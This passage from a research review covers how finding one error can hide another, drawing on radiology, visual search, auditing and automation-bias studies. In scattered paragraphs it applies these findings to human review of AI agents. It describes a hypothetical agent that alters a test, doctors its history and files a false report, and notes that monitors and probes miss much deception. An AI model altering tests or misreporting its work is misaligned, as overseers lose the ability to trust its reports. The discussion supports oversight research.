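With the checklist, the nodule no longer made the second abnormality harder to find, but only because accuracy was poor with or without the nodule. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the radiologists who had earlier read the same images while describing their search aloud (p < 0.001). The researchers concluded that recommending a checklist for this purpose was "not warranted".

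AuntMinnie's *A checklist*, a radiology news site's report on the experiment, adds that 18 of the 20 radiologists found the checklist tedious and time-consuming. Half said they would consider using one, and these readers were less accurate than the others (0.64 against 0.71) and lost more accuracy when a nodule was present.

The results may have been poor because the radiologists had to turn away from the image to consult the list. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016) therefore tested a spoken version in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest images, half of which showed an abnormality, again with and without a nodule. The nodule still made them substantially more reluctant to report the other abnormalities (p < 0.001), and the researchers concluded that the checklist had not reduced the effect.

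Adamo and colleagues wrote in their 2021 review that checklists "did affect SSM error rates", but a "not" is almost certainly missing. The sentence contrasts these experiments with others in which checklists helped, and neither original study supports the printed version.

Reading aloud has worked better, although nobody designed it as a remedy. In the 2000 experiment, 20 readers said where they were looking and what seemed suspicious as they went through 58 chest images. Adding a nodule didn't reduce the area under the curve, but a smaller effect remained when the researchers compared the two versions of each image for abnormalities that readers missed in only one.

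Berbaum and colleagues suggest that talking made readers more deliberate and systematic. But if being systematic were enough, the checklist should have worked as well. Their explanation is that readers who talk can still follow their own search order, while those using a checklist have to follow someone else's.

The benefit of reading aloud is hard to measure. The 2000 study, in which radiologists read aloud, didn't find the drop in accuracy that earlier film studies had found, but the radiologists of 2015 showed no such drop either, and they read in the ordinary way. They were, however, reluctant to report. Saying every suspicion out loud should help with that, but the 2000 results can't confirm it.

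Making readers search longer would be the most direct remedy for early stopping. Hartzell lists a minimum search time among remedies that failed to reduce misses significantly. But the same list includes removing the first target, which Cain and Mitroff found helped, so the list is weak evidence against longer searches.

Adamo and colleagues report that radiologists missed more second abnormalities on images taken with contrast dye than on plain X-rays. Doctors inject the dye to make suspicious areas stand out, and these bright areas may have drawn attention away from the rest of the image.

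### Taking the first target away and starting again

If a found target uses up attention or memory, removing it should help people find the next one, and a break long enough to forget it should help more. Airport screeners already do something like this when they take a suspicious item out of a bag and X-ray the bag again.

Cain, Biggs and colleagues imitated this procedure in seven experiments in *A Little Bit of History Repeating* (2014). People had up to 15 seconds to search 25 shapes for dark and pale Ts. A third of the displays contained one of each, a third contained a single T, and the rest had none. Clicking on a T ended the search, and the display came back later without that T. In the first experiment, the display returned after a half-second blank screen. In the others, people completed two to four unrelated searches before seeing it again.

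| Experiment | People | Found pale T when alone | Found pale T after dark T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Display returns after half a second | 12 | 60% | 50% |
| 2. Display returns three to five trials later | 12 | 66% | 61% |
| 3. As 2, with a different photograph behind each display | 12 | 57% | 60% |
| 4. As 3, and people know that displays will return | 12 | 59% | 57% |
| 5. As 4, with a coloured border on returning displays | 22 | 62% | 62% |
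| 6. As 3, with airport screeners | 16 | 57% | 61% |
| 7. As 4, with airport screeners | 13 | 65% | 66% |

The gap was statistically significant in the first experiment (p = 0.001) but not in any of the later ones. Cain and colleagues concluded that the delay freed working memory and eliminated the extra misses. The evidence for a benefit is good, but their explanation is doubtful.

Experiments 1 and 2 differ only in the delay, and with 12 people in each, gaps of nine and five points are too close to tell apart. The evidence for waiting comes from the later experiments, where the gap stayed near zero and some groups did slightly better on the second T.

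The results also need correcting for the order problem that Becker and colleagues described. Cain and colleagues left out the roughly 18% of two-target displays in which people found the pale T first. If people find a lone pale T 60% of the time, leaving those displays out would by itself lower the hit rate for a pale T after a dark T to about 51%. The actual rate in the first experiment was 50%, so finding the dark T first may have caused almost no extra misses for a delay to prevent.

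The same correction makes the delayed searches look better than Cain and colleagues realised. In experiments 2 to 5, the 58 people found the pale T 61% of the time, both when it was alone and after they had found a dark T. The corrected prediction for finding it after a dark T is about 53%, eight points lower, which suggests that waiting did more than offset the drop in detection after a first find.

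The likely reason is that they got an extra chance to search. When a display contained two Ts, people searched part of it before clicking on the dark one, then searched the whole display again later. When they missed a lone pale T, they never saw the display again. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, cite evidence that misses in this kind of task are largely random, so someone who overlooks a T is about as likely as before to find it on another try. A second search would therefore recover many misses even if finding the first T did not interfere with finding the second.

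This could also explain why the half-second break had so little effect. Other experiments show that people can resume an interrupted search after a short blank with little loss, so searchers given the break were probably continuing the old search rather than starting a new one.

Separate searches reduced misses for both students and professional screeners. They still helped when people knew that a display was a repeat, even when a coloured border marked it. Cain and colleagues see this as a reason to have a second person repeat the search, as some hospitals do with mammograms, but they recommend testing the method in each field before changing any rules. Their displays of Ts and Ls are very hard to remember, whereas a radiologist who returns to a distinctive X-ray may remember their first decision, and the second look is less useful if they start from that decision.

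## What do auditors do after they find an error?

Auditors usually check only a small part of a company's records, whereas people looking for letters on a screen and radiologists reading an X-ray can see the whole image. When auditors find an error, they therefore have to decide what it implies about records that nobody will check.

Auditors of listed American companies follow standards from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's current standard on sampling, they should *project* the errors in a sample, which means scaling them up to estimate the total error in all the records the sample came from. In the standard's example, an auditor checks every twentieth item in a list of 1,000 and finds $3,000 of overstatements. The sample is a twentieth of the list, so the projected error is $60,000.

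The auditor compares this projection with the *tolerable misstatement*, the largest error the account could contain without making the company's financial statements materially wrong. A projection just under the limit is not reassuring, because a different sample could easily have produced one above it.

The auditor should also consider what caused each error. Fraud ordinarily calls for a broader inquiry than a mistake does. If the errors are larger or more frequent than the auditor expected when assessing the risks, the auditor should revise that assessment and consider changing the other tests that relied on it.

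### Isolate or project?

Suppose a company records $10 million of stock in its warehouses. Its auditors check $500,000 of it, or 5%, and find that the records overstate its value by $5,000. If they project the whole error onto all the stock, they divide $5,000 by 5% and estimate a total overstatement of $100,000.

The auditors then learn that $4,000 of the error came from one mistyped delivery note. They decide this was a one-off and *isolate* it, which means counting it once and leaving it out of the projection. They project the remaining $1,000 to $20,000, then add back the $4,000 for a total of $24,000.

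If the tolerable misstatement is $80,000, the same sample fails the account on the first calculation and passes it comfortably on the second. Which calculation is right depends on whether the unchecked $9.5 million contains other errors as odd as the mistyped note.

Burgstahler and Jiambalvo argued in 1986 that auditors can seldom rule this out. *Isolating and correcting errors while auditing accounts*, by Hendriks, Kraaikamp and colleagues, sets out the 1986 argument using an urn of N balls, where black balls stand for correct records and red balls for errors. An auditor draws n objects and gets r red balls, some black ones and, unexpectedly, a red cube.

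Suppose an urn holds N objects, red objects represent errors, and a sample of n objects contains one red cube and r red balls. An auditor who projects everything counts the cube as one more red object and estimates N(r + 1)/n errors in the urn. An auditor who isolates the cube assumes it is the only odd shape in the urn and estimates 1 + (N − 1)r/(n − 1) errors. With 1,000 objects, a sample of 50 and one red ball besides the cube, the first estimate is 40 errors and the second is about 21.

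The second auditor has assumed that the urn contains no red cones or discs, meaning no errors with other unusual causes. But every accounting error is unusual in some respect, so an auditor who looks closely enough can find a reason to treat almost any error as isolated. A company could have hundreds of errors, each with a different cause, and its auditors could classify every one they found as isolated.

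### When isolating gives a better estimate

Wheeler, Dusenbury and Reimers (1997) replied that leaving an error out of the projection can make the estimate more precise if auditors know that the error doesn't recur. Projection is correct on average, but the estimate from a single sample can be far off. If only one of 1,000 invoices has a particular error, a sample of 50 will usually miss it and give an estimate of zero. One time in 20, the sample will include it, and projection will give an estimate of 20 errors.

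A calculation shows when each method is more accurate. Suppose some of the 1,000 invoices are wrong, each for a different reason, and auditors check 50 at random. The table gives the typical distance between each method's estimate and the truth (the square root of the average squared distance).

| One-off errors among 1,000 invoices | Typical distance if auditors isolate every error | Typical distance if auditors project every error |
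|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 20 | 19 | 19 |
| 40 | 38 | 27 |
| 100 | 95 | 41 |

Isolating one-off errors is more accurate than projecting them only when they are very rare. If the records contain K one-off errors and auditors check a fraction f of the records, the average squared difference between the estimated and true number of these errors is about (1 − f)²K² + f(1 − f)K for isolating and (1 − f)K/f for projecting. The two are equal when K is 1 + 1/f, so with a 5% sample, projecting is more accurate if there are more than 21 one-off errors.

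So Wheeler and colleagues are right about errors that auditors know to be rare. But auditors usually can't tell which row of the table applies, because a sample of 50 will often include exactly one odd error whether the invoices contain 10 such errors or 40.

The calculation also treats overestimates and underestimates of error as equally bad. For an auditor, an overestimate usually leads to extra work, whereas an underestimate can lead them to approve false accounts. Treating every error as isolated can never produce an overestimate, so all its mistakes are underestimates, which are more dangerous.

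### A second chance for bad accounts

Auditors have a better reason to isolate an error if they can show where errors of that kind could occur and then check everything there. Researchers call this evidence *containment information*. Hendriks and colleagues studied the isolation of errors because the Netherlands Court of Audit had long disagreed with government departments' auditors about whether to allow it.

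In their example, auditors sample 100 individual euros from an account of €1 million, so each sampled euro represents €10,000. They will accept a total error of up to €40,000. They find one error, in a payment to staff. For one error, the standard formula puts the upper limit on the total error at 4.75 × €10,000, or €47,500, at 95% confidence. This is more than €40,000, so the account fails.

The auditors then argue that this error could only happen in staff payments, which make up €200,000 of the account. They check all of those payments and find €5,000 of errors in total. The rest of the sample contained no errors, so they use the formula for a clean sample, which gives a limit of 3 × €10,000, or €30,000. Adding the €5,000 brings the new total to €35,000, and the account passes.

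Setting these errors aside seems reasonable, since the auditors now know the exact error in a fifth of the account. But it gives an account with too much error a second way to pass. Such an account can already pass because the sample happens to be clean, which the formula allows for in 5% of cases. Now it can also pass because its errors turn up in a few places that the auditors can check and set aside, which the formula does not allow for.

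Hendriks and colleagues calculated how often auditors would approve accounts with error rates above the allowed limit. They assumed a limit of 4%, a true error rate of 5%, a sample of about 120 euros and errors that nobody could correct. Auditors would wrongly approve an account 0.2% of the time if it had two equal groups of records, 11.5% of the time with seven groups and 59% with 17. If auditors treated every error as unique, they would almost always approve accounts in which 11% of the money was wrong. The chance of approval would fall below 5% only when more than 24% was wrong.

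With many small groups, a group can look clean because auditors checked only seven euros in it. They examine the groups where they found errors and assume the others are as clean as they look, although the others have just as many errors.

These figures show how bad the problem can get, because Hendriks and colleagues looked for cases in which isolation fails. When auditors used the smallest allowable sample and could not correct errors, the risk stayed within 5%, because an account with any error in its sample could never pass.

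The same choice arises when people sample the work of AI agents. Suppose a reviewer reads 50 of an agent's 1,000 runs and finds one altered test. Projecting that rate to all 1,000 runs gives an estimate of 20 altered tests, and the formula for one error gives an upper limit of 95. If the reviewer treats the altered test as a quirk of that task, the estimate is one. If the agent altered the test because of a faulty tool, the reviewer could check every run that used the tool, but should still check whether the agent alters tests for other reasons. This is an inference from auditing, because there is no direct test of how reviewers of AI agents handle such finds.

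### What auditors do in practice

Burgstahler and Jiambalvo found that a large majority of auditors preferred to isolate errors that seemed unique. They suspected that the details of an error make it look special. *The Effect of Containment Information and Error Frequency* (Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler, 1994) tested this by varying whether auditors had evidence that an error was limited to a well-defined group of records, and how common such errors seemed. Both mattered, but evidence of containment had a strong effect even when the error seemed common.

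This makes the auditors look more sensible than the urn argument implies, because they were responding to evidence about where else the error could be, not just to how odd it was. But being told that an error is contained is different from checking that it is, and the person offering the explanation may be the one who made the error.

Experience and structured audit methods seem to help. In *The Effects of Audit Structure and Experience on Auditors' Decisions* (1997), Hermanson gave 141 auditors from five of the six largest firms six errors each and asked whether they would project each error to the wider population or treat it as isolated. Auditors with more experience of the task projected more often, as did those from firms with more structured methods. The strength of the client's controls made no difference, which is odd because a company with weak controls is less able to stop an error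 from recurring.

Auditors also leave errors out of projections in real audits. Elder and Allen (1998), in *An empirical investigation of the auditor's decision to project errors*, went through the working papers of three large firms and found that the auditors often didn't project errors in inventory and in money owed by customers. The reason they recorded most often was that the error was too small to matter.

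That reason can itself be mistaken. In the warehouse example, $1,000 is trivial next to a limit of $80,000, but it projects to $20,000, a quarter of the limit. The auditors whose papers Elder and Allen read never explicitly considered *sampling risk*, the chance that a sample contains proportionately fewer errors than the account. They seem to have used containment mainly to exclude large errors, which affect a projection most.

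All of this research is from the 1980s and 1990s, and firms' methods may have improved since.

### More testing in the wrong place

An auditor can take an error seriously and still respond to it badly. For *How Do Audit Seniors Respond to Heightened Fraud Risk?* (2011), Hammersley, Johnstone and Kadous asked audit seniors, who plan and supervise much of the daily work, to adapt a standard audit plan for an invented company. Goizueta Newsroom, the news page of Kadous's business school, summarizes the study.

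The 54 seniors had more than three years' experience on average. The case contained clues to a fraud based on a real enforcement action. The company was shipping distributors more goods than they could sell, and recording sales of goods it hadn't delivered. The fraud involved only a small group of distributors.

Some of the seniors also learned that the company had a *material weakness*, a flaw in its internal controls serious enough to let a large error through. The weakness was in how the company recorded revenue, but it was unrelated to the fraud. The other seniors heard that the results of the control tests weren't available yet.

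The seniors who knew about the weakness paid more attention to the risk of fraud and made significantly more changes to the plan, but their plans were worse. Most of the changes were general increases in sample size, and few of these seniors aimed their tests at particular risks.

A larger random sample can still easily miss a fraud confined to a few transactions. If ten of 2,000 sales are false, a random sample of 50 has about a 22% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 100 about 40%. Testing every large sale to a distributor at the end of the quarter might catch them all with less work. Even when a false sale is in the sample, the auditor may not recognise it if the distributor has agreed to confirm the invoice. AS 2315 notes that auditors can examine every item and still fail to detect an error if they use the wrong test or don't recognise what they are looking at.

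Hammersley and colleagues also found that plans were better when seniors had identified more risk factors specific to the fraud. This fits the idea that seniors needed a theory of what was wrong, not just a suspicion that something was. But the experiment doesn't establish why the warning made plans worse. The seniors also worked alone, and in a real audit a manager might have caught the problem.

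For the payment program, the equivalent would be to read twice as many closing reports after finding the false one, which wouldn't reveal the altered test. A reviewer would do better to ask what the false report might be covering up, and then look there. Again, this applies a finding about auditors to a setting where nobody has tested it.

### Going easier on the next problem

Reporting one problem may also make auditors more lenient about another. *The Unintended Consequences of Material Weakness Reporting* (Bauer, Bucaro and Estep, 2020) is based on *psychological licensing*, the theory that people who have just done something dutiful feel freer to be less dutiful afterwards, often without realising it.

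In their first experiment, 89 audit seniors from two of the four largest firms imagined auditing a furniture maker. Some read that they and their team had decided to report a material weakness in the company's controls, while others read that they had found none to report. All then faced the same dispute over old stock recorded at $100.8 million. The audit team's evidence supported reducing its value by up to $75.6 million, but the company's finance chief wanted a reduction of only $39.8 million. The seniors stated the smallest reduction they would accept.

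The seniors who were reporting a weakness would accept a reduction about $9 million smaller than those who were not, in a case where $2 million counted as a significant amount. A weakness makes a company's accounts riskier, so reporting one should have made them stricter. The effect was similar when the weakness was in an unrelated account, but smaller and not statistically significant when it concerned the company's process for closing its books.

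The 118 auditors in the second experiment were more senior, all managers or above. Before seeing the case, some of them listed either three reasons why they maintain audit quality or three ways they do so. The two exercises had much the same effect, so the table combines them.

| Smallest acceptable reduction, in millions | No weakness to report | Reporting a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seniors | $68.9 | $59.5 |
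| Managers, no exercise | $64.8 | $53.0 |
| Managers, after the exercise | $52.9 | $64.8 |

The exercise removed the leniency among managers who were reporting a weakness (p = 0.035). But after the exercise, managers with no weakness to report became about $12 million more lenient (p = 0.065), which Bauer and colleagues hadn't predicted. They suggest that thinking about a goal makes people behave consistently, so managers who had raised no concerns at first continued to raise none. They propose using the exercise only after auditors decide to report a weakness, but they didn't test this.

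The evidence for leniency is moderate. Bauer and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and got p = 0.02 for the seniors and 0.06 for the managers who didn't do the exercise. Ordinary two-sided tests would double both figures. But two separate groups of professionals showed a similar gap.

Whether licensing explains the gap is less certain. Auditors reporting a weakness felt they had acted more dutifully, and those who felt more dutiful tended to see the company's figure as more legitimate. But the measure of dutifulness included whether the report had warned investors, so the auditors may simply have thought that warned investors needed less protection. Bauer and colleagues also considered whether auditors were giving way on the stock in exchange for the bad news about controls, but found no sign that those reporting a weakness saw the dispute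 as more of a negotiation.

If reviewers of AI agents behave the same way, someone who has just reported an agent's false claim might be too ready to accept the agent's explanation for a suspicious edit. Passing the edit to a teammate may not prevent this. Bauer and colleagues cite Kouchaki (2011) as evidence that licensing can occur even when other members of a person's group did the good deed.

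### Does one error hide another?

These failures differ from missing a second abnormality on an X-ray. An auditor who treats an error as isolated has misjudged how many others there are. The senior auditors in Hammersley's study searched more, but with the wrong tests. Those in Bauer's study had the second problem in front of them and let it through. A direct test of satisfaction of search would copy the nodule experiments by adding an easier-to-find error to one of two identical sets of accounts.

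Luippold (2009), in *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings*, tested a closely related question, whether managers could distract auditors on purpose. In the experiment, 76 auditors looked through a packaging company's accounts for unexplained changes from earlier years. The company had understated its pay costs by about $450,000, which let it beat analysts' profit forecasts. Luippold spread the error over several accounts to make it harder to spot.

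In half the versions of the case, the company's long-term assets also contained two easier errors that cancelled each other out. Separately, in half the versions, managers pointed auditors towards those assets by mentioning that the person in charge of them had left and been replaced by someone with little accounting experience.

| Share of auditors who found the hidden pay error | No easier errors | Two easier errors |
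|---|---|---|
| Managers said nothing about long-term assets | 32% (6 of 19) | 32% (6 of 19) |
| Managers pointed to long-term assets | 24% (5 of 21) | 47% (8 of 17) |

In the top row, which most closely matches the nodule experiments, adding easier errors made no difference. In the bottom row, auditors who had easier errors to find did better, which is the opposite of satisfaction of search. Of the auditors who could have found an easier error, 83% found at least one.

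Each group had only 19 auditors, though, so the easier errors could have raised or lowered detection by up to about 30 percentage points without this experiment revealing it. The gap in the bottom row isn't statistically significant either, but it is significant on Luippold's main measure, which gives auditors less credit for finding the pay error if they also listed accounts with nothing wrong (0.27 against 0.04, p = 0.02).

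Luippold, Kida and colleagues (2015) report in *Managing audits to manage earnings* that auditors did worst when managers pointed them to clean accounts and best when managers pointed them to accounts containing errors. Finding errors where managers had admitted a risk may have made auditors suspicious of everything else, while finding nothing there may have reassured them. But the evidence that pointing to a clean area does harm by itself is weak, because the difference between 24% and 32% is small.

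This seems to conflict with the leniency Bauer and colleagues found. Their explanation is that Luippold's auditors only noted errors privately, whereas Bauer's auditors were going to announce a weakness publicly, which could make them feel they had done their duty. No experiment has compared private and public findings directly, so this remains a guess. The tasks also differed, since Luippold's auditors had to spot an error and Bauer's had to decide how much of a known problem to tolerate.

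Luippold's auditors didn't stop early either. When managers said nothing about long-term assets, auditors spent 41 minutes on the accounts that contained easier errors and 35 minutes on those that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they had no time limit. In a real audit with a fixed budget, time spent on easy errors leaves less time to find hidden ones.

### Deciding when to stop

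Few researchers have studied how auditors decide they have seen enough. In *Identifying Auditor Stopping Rules in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, White and Harding asked 20 experienced auditors in Sydney to think aloud while they looked for the main risks in auditing a wine producer. The file held 89 documents, and the auditors could read as many as they liked. On average they read about half, and they generally found fewer than half of the seven significant risks.

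White and Harding sorted the auditors' remarks into three ways of deciding when to stop. Sometimes auditors stopped when they had enough evidence or were no longer learning much. Sometimes they worked through a mental list of things to check. Most often they built up a picture of the company and stopped when nothing in it clashed with what they knew about such businesses. Every auditor used this last method, and it accounted for 42% to 95% of the reasoning that White and Harding coded.

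White and Harding conclude that building a picture of the company leads to better results, but their evidence is mixed. Auditors who relied on it more tended to find more risks (a correlation of 0.45, p = 0.048). Yet when the researchers split the auditors into two groups, those who relied on it more found 2.8 risks on average and the others found 3.4, a difference that could easily be chance. Half the auditors had a 20-item checklist. Most of them ignored it, much as many radiologists disliked theirs, and a few used it at the end to review their work.

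The study doesn't show whether finding one risk made auditors stop sooner, because every auditor had the same file. But stopping when everything fits together is close to what Tuddenham suspected radiologists of doing, and a deceiver can exploit it. In the payment program, a reviewer who stops once the test, the doctored history and the report agree would stop at the conclusion the agent's changes lead to.

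## Does a machine's flag narrow what people find?

In the experiments described so far, a person usually made the first find. When companies monitor AI agents, software usually makes it, and a person then decides what to do about the flag. They might search the whole run or look only where the flag points. Most of the evidence about how people respond to such flags comes from medicine, where doctors have long used *computer-aided detection* (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on an image.

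Radiologists hoped that CAD would help them find second abnormalities. Adamo and colleagues report that when Berbaum's group tested this, radiologists missed second abnormalities about as often on marked images as on plain ones. Adamo and colleagues also cite work by Schartz as a possible exception. Contrast dye, as described earlier, seems to have made radiologists miss more abnormalities.

American regulators seem to have expected some radiologists to rely on the software's marks. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (2009), a review of the technology, the Food and Drug Administration required radiologists to read a mammogram (a breast X-ray) before seeing any marks, and not to disregard a finding because the software hadn't marked it. But in one study the review cites, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. They probably didn't rely on the marks much, so results from that period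 may not apply to newer, more accurate software.

### Looking longer at the lesion and less at the rest

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 12 Dutch radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists first read the mammograms unaided, then read them again at least seven weeks later with AI software. The software gave each woman a risk category and, when the radiologist clicked a button, marked suspicious regions.

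With the software, the average AUROC rose from 0.93 to 0.97 (p < 0.001). The radiologists looked at lesions for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. They spent about the same total time on each woman with or without the software.

In *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, Gommers (2026) adds that the radiologists covered 7.5% of the breast before switching on the marks and 4.7% afterwards. They had already searched the image once by then, so their coverage might have narrowed on a second pass even without marks.

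The narrower search did no visible harm. The radiologists missed cancer in 115 of 900 readings with the software, compared with 165 without it. But the experiment could hardly have revealed any harm from looking mainly at the software's marks, because the software almost never missed a cancer. It put none of the 75 women with cancer in its low-risk category, and its AUROC was 0.99.

The results for four women with cancer hint at what happens when the software rates a cancer only "intermediate". Radiologists caught the cancer in 22 of 48 readings without the software and 19 of 48 with it. That difference is far too small to rely on, but for one of the women, the number of radiologists who wanted further tests fell from eight without the software to four with it.

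### Trusting the software's silence

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) at the University of Nottingham tested what happens when the software is wrong. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with AI marks. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed and mammograms from 14 healthy women that it had wrongly marked.

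On the cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software (p < 0.01). For a typical reader, that was a drop from ten of the 14 cancers to five or six. Taib and colleagues attribute this to *automation bias*, or relying too heavily on an automated system.

The readers' eyes moved slightly less often over these images, at 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. This 6% drop seems too small to explain why detections fell by nearly half. The readers may have looked at many of these cancers and decided they were harmless, though the fixation rate doesn't show where they looked.

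The readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women whom the software had wrongly marked, up from 21%. This complicates the explanation, because simply obeying the marks would have made the readers worse. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such woman, to whom the software gave three marks with low suspicion scores. The number of readers who wrongly wanted further tests for her fell from six of ten to two of ten, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

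The readers may have been more reluctant to report anything the second time, as the radiologists in the 2015 study were when a nodule was present. That would explain both results. The Nottingham experiment can't rule this out, because everyone read the images unaided first and no group read them twice without the software.

A second experiment in Gommers's thesis addresses both problems. Nine Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms three times, in an order that varied between radiologists: without AI, with AI marks shown on request, and with AI marks shown immediately. The software was wrong in 48 cases, meaning it gave a cancer a low score or a healthy woman a high one. The table shows the radiologists' AUROC.

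| Cases | No AI | Marks on request | Marks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software right (102) | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| Software wrong (48) | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| All (150) | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.829 |

The radiologists did worse than guessing on the 48 cases even without help, because images that mislead software often mislead people too. The software's mistakes made their performance significantly worse. Reluctance alone can't explain this, because it doesn't change the AUROC, so this is better evidence of automation bias than the Nottingham result, although most of the 48 cases were healthy women with high scores. On the few missed cancers, sensitivity fell from 27% to 20% when marks were shown on request and to 12% when they were shown immediately, but neither drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

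Letting the radiologists choose when to see the software's marks didn't help. But they saw its overall risk category as soon as they opened each case, so they never formed an opinion entirely on their own. The study therefore didn't test the old rule of reading first and consulting the software afterwards.

Doctors often have a reason to trust the software when it flags nothing. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), many of the doctors reading the scans assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch as much as possible, so they saw their job as weeding out false alarms and worried little about missed aneurysms.

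That division of labour is sensible if the software catches nearly everything, but monitors for AI agents often don't. The probe for false claims described earlier missed most deceptive runs at its strictest threshold. A reviewer who treated the unflagged parts of a run as clean would be relying on the probe far more than its record justifies.

### Eighteen misses instead of 211

In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a tiny camera that films the small bowel, and a doctor searches thousands of frames for ulcers, bleeding and other lesions. Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, had two experienced doctors read 249 of these videos from six hospitals. Both doctors read every video, one with AI software that drew boxes around possible lesions and the other without it. Each doctor had the software for about half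 of the videos.

Doctors missed 18 of 1,550 lesions when they read with the software and 211 when they read without it. They were also quicker with it, averaging 13.7 minutes per reading instead of 17.9. But they recorded no lesions that the software hadn't boxed, even though they had reviewed each video in full.

This may just mean that the software left the doctors almost nothing to add. It had boxed all 1,532 lesions in the assisted readings, so at most 18 of the known lesions lacked a box. It did this by drawing a lot of boxes, an average of 1,470 per video, or roughly one for every seven frames. About 63% of the boxes contained no confirmed lesion. Almost anything a doctor noticed would probably have had a box already.

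It could also mean that the doctors stopped finding things for themselves. Unaided doctors found all 18 lesions missed in the assisted readings, so those lesions were visible. This explanation depends on how many of the 18 had no box. Miyazono and colleagues say that bubbles or debris often partly obscured the missed lesions, or that the lesions lay at the edge of the frame. The software therefore probably missed some of them too.

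Suppose five of the 18 lesions had no box. If assisted doctors searched the unboxed parts of a video as well as unaided doctors did, each of these five should have been as likely to turn up in the assisted reading as in the unaided one. The chance that all five would turn up only in the unaided reading is then at most 1 in 32. If all 18 lacked a box, the chance would be less than 1 in 250,000. If only one or two did, the result would be unremarkable. These figures treat the lesions as independent, which isn't quite right when several come from the same patient.

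So the software probably flagged nearly all the lesions, at least those that people can find, and the doctors may also have stopped looking beyond what it flagged. We can't tell from the count how close it came to flagging them all, because the 1,550 lesions exclude any that both doctors missed.

*Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software* (2022), an earlier study of chest X-rays, reports that the software missed 13 lesions and at least one doctor found 12 of them. If every reviewer waits for the software's marks, they could miss findings like these without anyone noticing, because the total number of findings still goes up.

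### Correct flags that people reject

People also reject correct flags. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* (2012), six readers dismissed 32 of 192 correct marks, or 17%. Most of the dismissed marks were on hard-to-see nodules. In the 2022 study, doctors who had missed a lesion unaided accepted a correct mark on it in only 78 of 117 cases.

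People can lose the benefit of good software by rejecting its correct flags. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis Improves the Detection of Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer on Multiparametric-MRI* (2021), the software alone found more than 84% of the lesions, but inexperienced readers found 61% with or without it.

One possible cause is that a false flag makes people doubt a true one beside it. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and an AI system acted as first readers. Four other radiologists then reviewed every woman's images with one first reader's marks on them, and could accept, reject or add marks. The researchers randomly assigned whether the marks came from the AI or a person, and whether the reviewer knew which.

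The reviewers rejected 13 correct marks, all made by the AI. In one case, the AI correctly marked a cancer in the right breast and wrongly marked the left, and the reviewer rejected the correct mark. In another, the AI correctly marked cancers in both breasts and the reviewer rejected both marks, so reviewers can reject correct marks even when there is no false one. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that false alerts may have overloaded the reviewers, but also that the tumours were small or subtle and the AI's boxes were imprecise. To separate these causes, researchers would need to show reviewers the same correct mark with and without a false one nearby, which none of these studies did.

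Some of the reviewers' scepticism towards the AI was useful. When first opinions were equally accurate, the odds that the reviewer would reach the correct answer were about twice as high if the opinion came from the AI, mainly because reviewers rejected its false alarms. They also corrected more of the first reader's mistakes when they knew who had made them (19.1% against 13.6%, p = 0.029).

These studies suggest that people check what software marks more carefully than what it leaves unmarked. If reviewers of AI agents do the same, they would catch many of a monitor's false alarms but few of the problems it misses. This is an inference from studies of medical images, and reading a command log is a different task.

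### A correct flag with something else nearby

The payment program raises a narrower question. The monitor correctly flagged the false report but missed the altered test. The medical equivalent is an image with two lesions where the software marks only one. Does that correct mark make a doctor more likely to miss the other lesion?

In *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) describe an invented case in which a radiologist agrees with an AI's flag on a lesion in the left breast, stops searching and misses a suspicious cluster of calcium specks in the right breast. They class the effect as theoretical and say that direct evidence from breast imaging is limited.

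None of the studies above isolates it either. Twelve of the women in the 2025 eye-tracking experiment had two or three lesions, but radiologists could mark only one suspicious area on each view. The main results also depended on whether radiologists recalled the woman for tests, so finding one lesion and missing another still counted as a success. Gommers notes that the limit of one mark might have encouraged satisfaction of search.

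The capsule videos often contained several lesions, and some of the 18 misses may be this kind of case. But nobody can tell without knowing which misses lacked a box and whether the same doctor would have found those lesions in an unmarked video.

Berbaum's old CAD test may come closest to testing this. Chest software of that period mainly looked for lung nodules. If the marks pointed to the added nodule and not the other abnormality, the test compared a correctly flagged first find with an unflagged one. The result would then be mildly reassuring, since the marks didn't make the second abnormality harder to find, though it would also mean that they didn't help.

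Some evidence suggests that marks don't always stop people from looking elsewhere. Sossavi and colleagues show two cases in which the AI wrongly marked one breast and missed a cancer in the other, but the reviewer found it. However, a reviewer who has just rejected a false mark still has no explanation for what is wrong, if anything, while one who has confirmed a correct mark may feel that the case is solved.

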